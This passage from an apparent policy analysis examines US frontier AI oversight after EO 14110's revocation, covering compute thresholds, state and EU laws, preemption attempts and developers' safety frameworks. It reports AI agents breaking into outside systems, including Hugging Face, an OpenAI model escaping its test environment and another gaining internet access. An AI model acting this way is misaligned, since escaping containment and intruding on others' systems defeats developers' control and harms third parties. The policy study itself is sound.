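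Several other parts of Biden's policy did not depend on EO 14110. The AI Safety Institute and its voluntary testing agreements could continue, although the institute had a difficult year. Biden's October 2024 memorandum on national security and his January 2025 order on data centres were also separate documents. The text of the data-centre order mentions both the memorandum and EO 14110 (Federal Register, 2025).

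The legal power to demand reports survived too, because Section 705 is an act of Congress and the delegation to Commerce came from a different order. The revocation removed the instruction to use that power on AI. EO 14179, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces in full, does not forbid BIS from surveying AI companies, so Trump's officials could have sent the 2024 questions again at any time. When the administration sought early access to frontier models in June 2026, it chose a voluntary process, although the Congressional Research Service noted that some tasks in EO 14409 resembled those in the order Trump had revoked.

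### Which models developers would have had to report

Biden set the general threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, more than nearly every existing model had used. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists xAI's Grok 3 as the first model estimated to have exceeded it. Grok 3 was released in February 2025, a month after the revocation.

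The order almost certainly covered at least one model, xAI's Grok 3. Section 4.2 required developers to report planned and current training. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, so it must have been preparing the model for months, while the section was still in force, and it probably did much of the training then. BIS keeps survey answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what xAI reported.

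OpenAI released GPT-4.5 the same month. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days to train it. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the run achieved 40% of that, a typical figure, the total was between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations, which puts GPT-4.5 over the threshold. At 30%, the low end would fall just under it.

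| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Probably not |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ | Probably |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Perhaps |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Probably not |

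These estimates come from outsiders, and some of them are rough. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative", and its range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to the threshold. The figure for Grok 4 is firmer, and in 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship, yet its final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, because the company had found that it could gain more by scaling up post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run. GPT-5's total development probably took more computation than GPT-4.5's once experiments are included, but the proposed rule counted only a single training run. Developers also had a practical reason to avoid very large runs. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch, said in the news outlet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ operations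 would need at least 200,000 chips, in a year that OpenAI began with about 500,000. He called it "pretty irresponsible" to tie up so much hardware that the company needed for users and experiments.

GPT-5 might still have come to officials' attention. The rule's definition of a dual-use foundation model doesn't include a compute threshold, so once OpenAI had notified BIS of any large training run, officials could have asked about its other models. OpenAI might have objected, since BIS wrote that it intended the requirements for models above the thresholds. The department could also have lowered the threshold, although it seemed more inclined to raise it to limit how many companies it covered.

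The rule would have covered more models over time. Epoch projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80. That count includes foreign models and excludes any that companies keep private, so it doesn't predict how many reports American developers would have filed. Epoch estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a developer at half the threshold would cross it in about five months. By late 2026 the rule would very likely have applied to every leading American developer, so the revocation removed considerably more reporting in 2026 than in January 2025.

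### Whether the rule would have lasted

That counterfactual assumes the rule would have survived in court. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argued that Biden had no authority to impose the reporting duty, because Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows only demands for information that help to administer the Act. The Act exists to secure supplies of goods for national defence, and AI models were not scarce. Mehra thought Biden's real purpose was to prepare for future regulation and to address harms such as bias and disinformation. She added that judges might apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to read a power of great economic or political importance into a vaguely worded statute.

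Mehra's objection is weaker against section 4.2 than against the order's general aims. The list of required test results includes biological weapons and hacking but not bias or disinformation. BIS also defended its rule by arguing that the armed forces would soon depend on these models and had to know whether they were reliable and secure. Mehra thought courts would probably accept a narrower order requiring companies to disclose security vulnerabilities, if Trump presented it as a defence against foreign adversaries. She came close to conceding that the government could compel much of the same information under a better-drafted order.

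Bullock answered that Congress has defined "national defense" to include protecting critical infrastructure, and that nothing in the Act restricts BIS to one-off surveys. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Bullock added that only a company subject to the rule could readily sue, and none seemed inclined to. Bullock was writing in October 2024, and a single developer could later have decided to sue.

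Congress was probably a greater danger to the rule than the courts. Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and section 705 is not among the exceptions in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Even under a president who wanted the reports, BIS would have lost its power to compel them for some weeks. Congress then renewed the Act only for short periods, first to January 30, 2026, and then to September 30, and each renewal would have given opponents a chance to forbid its use on AI. (Trump was still using the Act that October, in an attempt to lower fuel prices, as reported in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.)

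### What the information was worth

Defenders of the rule could accept all this and still argue that officials would have learned something valuable. Six months' notice of a large training run would have given them time to prepare tests, warn the operators of likely targets or start work on defences. BIS planned to use the reports to decide whether the government should invest in countering dangerous capabilities or preventing the theft of models. BIS also had commercial uses in mind. Lawyers writing for Inside Government Contracts told clients that the survey could help the government choose models secure enough to buy for defence.

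Bullock argued that running a modest system first could teach BIS officials what to ask for and how to interpret the answers, which they would need to know under most of the stricter schemes proposed for frontier AI. Starting this way also partly answers Ball's worry that early regulation locks a country into the wrong arrangement, because a government that only collects reports has not yet committed to a remedy. Libertarian critics saw the open-ended questions as the danger, since BIS could keep widening them without Congress's approval.

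The benefit of the reports depended heavily on who read them. They were kept confidential from the public and from outside researchers, who might have spotted a weak test or an implausible claim. Officials without technical staff could have filed them unread. Officials who found something alarming would have had to persuade the developer or use another law, as the government did in June 2026 when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models. The reports would have given them more time to decide whether such a step was necessary.

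## State and European laws that took effect during the turn

In January 2025, no law in force in the United States or Europe required frontier developers to have a plan for catastrophic risk. By December 2026, California and the European Union had such laws in force, and New York and Illinois had passed similar ones that take effect on January 1, 2027. Binding duties grew while federal policy loosened, which counts against the critics' third premise, that nothing equivalent replaced federal oversight. But the new laws serve a different purpose from the reporting duty that Trump revoked, and federal policymakers have been trying to override the state laws since before California passed the first of them.

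### What the laws require

The state columns below follow AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The European column covers the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
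|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million a year | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| What developers publish | Safety framework; a risk report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | A summary of the training data |
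| What they send officials | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus owners and contacts | The same as New York | Notice of each covered model within two weeks; documents on request |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
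| Power to stop a release | None | None, if the developer has filed its details and paid a fee | The same as New York | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

The three states made the safety framework, which companies had promised voluntarily in Seoul, a legal obligation. A large developer must publish one and follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue if it does not. The developer still writes the framework and decides which test results would delay or prevent a model's release. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may publish the risk report for a new model on the day of release, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand.

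The states define a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a frontier model, the developer might have nothing to report until somebody got hurt. An incident also counts if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

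New York's law comes closest to a licensing requirement. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement lists owners and contact details, not safety information, and the fine for not filing one is $1,000 a day. The more promising provision creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting rules without new legislation.

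Illinois added a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company and may read what it redacts from its public documents. No other state requires such an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the law firm Skadden. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework would pass.

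The state fines are small. They apply only to large developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. European fines could be large enough to matter. At the maximum that Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover would pay $600 million, or 3%.

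The European duties are also more substantive. Developers must test their models and reduce the risks they find. These include cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A code of practice that most leading American developers signed in 2025 (Meta refused) spells out the duties and gives developers two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its type. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order changes and have a model taken off the market, according to Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. These powers apply only within the EU.

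### Compared with the revoked federal duty

The state laws require developers to have a safety policy, disclose information to the public and report accidents, none of which the reporting duty in EO 14110 required. They also cover models that a company uses internally and never sells, and forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois protect safety staff who report dangers. All of these duties are in statutes, so a governor cannot cancel them on the first day in office, the way Trump cancelled Biden's order.

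The federal duty also had advantages over the state laws. The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have given federal officials advance notice of large training runs, which no state gets. It also covered owners of very large computing clusters, whom the state laws do not cover, and it had no revenue threshold. A new company with billions of dollars from investors and no sales would have had to report its plans to Commerce, but in California it only has to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents. None of the new laws has an equivalent of Biden's lower threshold for biological models.

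The main thing the United States lost was confidential notice to its national-security agencies before a model was trained. California may forward incident reports to the federal government, and New York may share reports with other public bodies, but incident reports describe what has already gone wrong. EU law comes closer to replacing the lost notice. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10²⁵ operations, and it can learn this before training starts. The EU threshold is lower than Biden's, so it also covers models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which probably fell below his. But American agencies have no right to see the notices sent to the Commission. The federal testing agreements of 2026 restored some early access to models, but only from companies that chose to give it.

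No American law required frontier developers to do anything specific about catastrophic risk between the revocation in January 2025 and the start of SB 53 in January 2026. European duties began in mid-2025, but nobody could enforce them yet.

### Attempts to override the state laws

The main threat to the state laws during the turn was *preemption*, federal action that prevents states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. Republicans in Congress first tried this in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. It would have blocked SB 53, then still a bill, and the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had passed in June. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but failed.

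On December 11, 2025, Trump instead ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that, in the administration's view, interfered with interstate commerce or conflicted with federal law. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list could lose part of their federal broadband funding. Trump cited Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a bad law. But he also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that compelled developers to disclose information in ways that violated the First Amendment, and SB 53 and similar laws mostly require disclosure. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override the states' own.

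Trump had also asked his advisers for a bill. This led to the March 2026 legislative framework, in which the White House urged Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI but to let states keep general laws such as those protecting children and consumers.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had drafted a bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI would undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

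The Obernolte–Trahan draft was stricter than Illinois law, at least on audits, so preemption does not always mean less oversight. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them, whereas the 2026 draft would have replaced them with a federal rule that might have been better or worse.

By December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals, and all three state laws still stood. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that EPIC, a privacy organisation, had contested every federal preemption move since the previous December (*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith, Klaassen and Klonick (2026) expect AI laws to keep differing between states, but see a chance of a federal standard and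 tougher oversight. A bill that only cancelled the state laws now looks unlikely, although Trump could veto a strict replacement, and the administration can still sue the states.

### European delays and the first enforcement

The EU softened the AI Act, but mostly in provisions that matter little for catastrophic risk. The omnibus law, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates. The year in which those duties applied without enforcement was already in the Act when the EU adopted it in 2024, so it was not a result of the 2025 turn.

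The AI Office's whole model evaluation unit had 36 people when the office began enforcing the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, the office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission asked developers for details of their cybersecurity, safety and copyright practices (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

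In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which the companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

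Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's agent had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI filed a serious-incident report, but *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests the law may not have required one. If the exemption applies, Europe's strong powers do not cover the stage where a loss of control might well begin. The state laws are better on this point because they cover internal use, but their narrow definition of an incident could exclude a break-in that injured nobody.

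Outsiders can see much less of how California enforces SB 53. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and officials do not have to publish anonymised summaries until 2027. The state did sue OpenAI in November 2026 over that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Whether the turn caused the laws, or weakened them

If states passed AI laws because the federal government had withdrawn from regulating AI, then the turn prompted laws that partly offset its own effect. The EU's law cannot have been a response to the turn, because it entered into force earlier, in August 2024.

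California's legislators had also started earlier. In 2024, with EO 14110 in force, they passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which was much stricter than SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 put their recommendations into law, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, thirteen days before EO 14110 was revoked. None of the sixteen findings that open the law mentions a federal retreat.

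Other evidence points the opposite way. SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and public computing. Wiener added the transparency duties in July 2025, after the experts had reported and days after the Senate struck the moratorium. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom mentioned guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing. A year later, with federal policy moving away from safety, he signed SB 53 and called it a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records.

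New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act after the revocation. The law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describes California and New York as creating a state-led approach "in the absence of federal legislation", but Congress had passed no frontier AI law under Biden either. Illinois fits the offset theory best. Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, wrote that the Illinois law built on California's and New York's to create a state-driven national standard. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

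California would probably have passed something like SB 53 under any president, though the turn may well have encouraged other states to follow. Without the turn, the country would probably have had both SB 53 and the federal reports, so SB 53 is probably not a benefit of the turn that offsets the loss of those reports. It still makes the loss smaller, because developers must now publish some of what they would have told the Commerce Department.

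The claim that threats of preemption weakened the laws before they passed rests mainly on New York. The bill the legislature approved in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that ban, cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced a test based on computing with the $500 million revenue threshold, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

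Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump's order, on condition that legislators agreed to amend it. Her stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The timing suggests that the threat of federal preemption may also have influenced her, though it doesn't appear in her memo, because copying California weakened the usual argument for preemption, that state rules conflict.

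California's law was narrow because Newsom had rejected the stronger bill before Trump was elected. Illinois passed the strictest of the three laws after the December order and the March framework, despite the administration's strong opposition, so its legislators were not deterred from passing a strong bill. Legislators in other states may have decided not to introduce bills at all for fear of that opposition, but this would be much harder to detect.

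## Whether developers' safety practices loosened

The claim that the turn changed little depends on developers having kept restraining themselves, because hardly anything else restrained them for most of 2025. Critics such as Ó hÉigeartaigh expected this self-restraint to weaken.

For the critics to be right, practices must have loosened and federal policy must have helped cause it. A company may relax its rules for other reasons, such as a rival catching up or the rules proving unworkable. Practices may also have become stricter since January 2025, but less strict than they would have been without the turn. Promises can also differ from conduct, since a company can drop a promise it would never have kept, or test a model thoroughly without having promised to.

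### The sequence of changes

| Date | Developer | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Up to six months of model improvements between full risk assessments, instead of three | Looser |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | First safety frameworks | Stricter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Revised framework, with a clause about careless rivals | Mixed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | New safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Stricter |
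| July and August 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 released without a safety report; numerical thresholds dropped | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No more general promise to pause; regular risk reports | Mostly looser |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Pause in some frontier training; more monitoring | Stricter |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Second pause, until October 1 | Stricter |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Review before a model moves from research to staff use to release | Stricter |

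Anthropic was already relaxing some rules under Biden, and OpenAI took its strictest measures about nineteen months after the revocation. In between, companies loosened some practices and tightened others, sometimes in the same document.

The frameworks published in February 2025 appeared then because companies had promised in Seoul to publish them by the Paris summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that by the end of the year twelve companies had a framework and six had not kept their promise to publish one. Only one of the six, Inflection AI, is American. So the change of government did not stop the large American developers from keeping the promise they made under Biden, though they had probably drafted much of their frameworks before Trump took office.

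In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. These include programs called classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step in July when it released ChatGPT agent, which it chose, as a precaution, to treat as highly capable in biology. The American and British institutes also kept testing new models, and in August Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's models.

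Anthropic relaxed one part of its new standard before having to meet it. On May 14, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it decided that its security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from theft. The argument is reasonable, but it would be more reassuring if Anthropic had made it well before the deadline.

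### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published eighteen days after the revocation, reaffirmed the company's promises at Bletchley and Seoul. OpenAI then revised its framework in April, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

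The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes this narrower than it sounds. OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has released or developed such a system. It may then lower its own safeguards against that kind of danger only if it:

- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledges the change publicly;
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

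The reasoning is based on marginal risk. If anyone can already get help with a pathogen from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. But the least careful company then sets the standard, and the others only have to be slightly more careful. Stelling and colleagues note that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could cause standards to decline together.

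OpenAI also changed which dangers it regularly tests for. It made AI self-improvement a separate category, alongside hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It dropped persuasion and moved nuclear weapons and autonomous replication (a model surviving and copying itself without human help) to a list of subjects for further research. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause about rivals and of the end of mandatory testing for disinformation. The change to replication matters more for catastrophic risk. Replication was one of the four dangers that EO 14110 had asked developers about.

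OpenAI attributed the change to lessons from its own testing, outside experts and experience in the field. It did not mention federal policy, but that proves little, since no company would want to announce that it was relaxing its rules because it could. The timing fits the 2025 turn to AI opportunity, but Anthropic had already introduced a similar clause in October 2024, before the presidential election.

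Reports that OpenAI was testing more hastily also cover a longer period than the 2025 turn. The Decoder reported that safety reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4's release in March 2023.

State and European law later reversed some of the narrowing. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complied with California's law and the EU's code of practice. The framework again covers nuclear and radiological weapons. It also covers harmful manipulation, which closely resembles the persuasion category OpenAI had dropped a year earlier.

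### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a safety report, called a model card or system card, with each major model. In 2025 several of these reports were late or missing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

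The most serious case was xAI's. Stelling and colleagues found that it released Grok 4 in July without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded them on hacking tests. xAI removed the thresholds from the final framework, which it published in August.

Some safety reports were late before 2025 too. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, while Biden's EO 14110 was in force, and published its system card in August. But of the 2025 cases, the loss of federal oversight probably mattered most for Grok 4. The model was well above the order's threshold, so under the Commerce Department's proposed rule, officials could have demanded the test results that xAI had not published, though they could not have delayed the release.

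### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with two lists. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing protections against biological misuse. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. Security strong enough to keep out most state-backed thieves is now on the second list. In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing a set of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

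In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. The first promise bears on the argument that an American lead makes the world safer, because it commits a developer in writing to use a lead for caution. But it applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and in a close race it will rarely have such evidence.

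The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, note that even the first version had an escape clause for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to cover any competitor about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They still consider the v3.0 change a loss, because breaking a public promise would have harmed the company to some degree, and because other developers may copy the change without also adopting the reports. They note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use.

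Anthropic (2026) blamed the change on a combination of "an anti-regulatory political climate", test results too ambiguous to convince anyone of the danger, and requirements for future models that a company could hardly meet alone. It added that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little headway at the federal level. This statement is direct evidence that the turn affected a developer's commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 announcement contains nothing similar.

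How much weight it deserves depends on what would have happened without the turn to opportunity. Anthropic's central worry was that if it stopped, less careful companies would carry on and set the pace. Only a binding rule on every developer's safeguards, not a duty to report, would have solved this problem, and Congress had not come close to passing one under Biden. Still, a government more interested in safety could have made such a rule seem more likely. It could also have helped with security. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that the highest level of protection for model weights was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

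Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had pushed for it for about a year by February 2026 and saw it mainly as a way to fix design flaws. He thought the poor outlook for regulation was already well known by then. One flaw, which Williams and Freund also describe, was that Anthropic might have to stop work if a model crossed the next threshold, so everyone had a reason to conclude that it had not. That problem did not depend on who was president. But Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite around early 2025, when the turn was just beginning, so his account does not rule out political influence. Federal policy probably contributed to the change, though Anthropic might well have made it anyway.

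Anthropic has cited competition more often than politics in its explanations. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

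Anthropic kept losing support over the decision. On November 18, 2026, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the dropped commitment. Anthropic had faced a similar charge in August. It replied that its commitment to safe scaling had not changed and that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure in July that Claude had broken into outside systems during tests weakened that defence.

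### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence about a forthcoming model, Astra, which appeared to be near the "Critical" level for hacking. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, not only before release.

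To that extent a voluntary framework worked, since it called for more caution at a certain point and OpenAI was more cautious. But in April 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. When Astra approached that level sixteen months later, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, which mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios.

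*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's extra monitoring at about 20%. That is far more than the Commerce Department's reporting rule would have cost, and OpenAI accepted it without a federal order. Cost can explain why a company delays a safeguard, but evidently it is not decisive once the company itself clearly sees the danger.

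OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20, when a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on October 1. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those nuclear operators prepare. OpenAI called this an aspiration, and by November it had made some progress towards it. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes frontier training without live internet access, a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds, and a review each time a model moves closer to public release.

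These measures are much stricter than anything OpenAI did in 2024, and they count against the view that the turn led developers to abandon caution. But they followed failures, and OpenAI's self-restraint became strict only after a model had escaped. This delay would show an effect of policy only if the revoked rules would have made OpenAI act sooner.

### What the scoring studies measured

Several groups have tried to score companies' safety practices. Most of the scores are low, but few can show whether those practices changed.

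*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden White House. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own publications showed it had met. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

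A zero meant that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies have good reasons to keep their defences against theft private, so the figure for weight security probably understates what they did. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2024, three weeks before the revocation, and had no earlier round for comparison. Their study therefore cannot measure the effect of the turn, but it describes the starting point. While EO 14110 was in force and the White House was asking for cooperation, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised.

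Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%, so higher scores were achievable. The study also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. It did not assess whether companies followed their frameworks, and it came out before Anthropic's rewrite. Comparing its scores directly with SaferAI's 2024 ratings would be misleading, because those also covered other kinds of document.

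In a third study, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used affordance analysis, a method from the study of design, to classify each provision of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by what it allows, encourages or demands. They also compared the framework's coverage with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk. They concluded that the framework requests evaluations for only three of the 24, requires none, and lets OpenAI's chief executive overrule the internal safety group.

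The last point is important, though he already had that power under the 2023 version. The other points are less damaging than they look. Many of the 24 categories, such as unfair discrimination and inequality, lie outside catastrophic risk. By this standard, a voluntary policy can hardly "demand" anything, because the company can always ignore it. The result is a good argument for laws, but it is not evidence of loosening, because the researchers did not apply the method to the earlier version.

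Two indices that allow comparison over time moved in opposite directions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, raised its overall grades for the three leading developers between December 2024 and December 2025: Anthropic from C to C+, OpenAI from D+ to C+, and Google DeepMind from D+ to C. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Both groups changed their indicators between editions, and the transparency index also added companies, so the size of either change is uncertain. Mistral, a French company, was among those whose transparency scores fell sharply, which suggests that US policy was not the only cause of the decline.

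### Different companies under the same government

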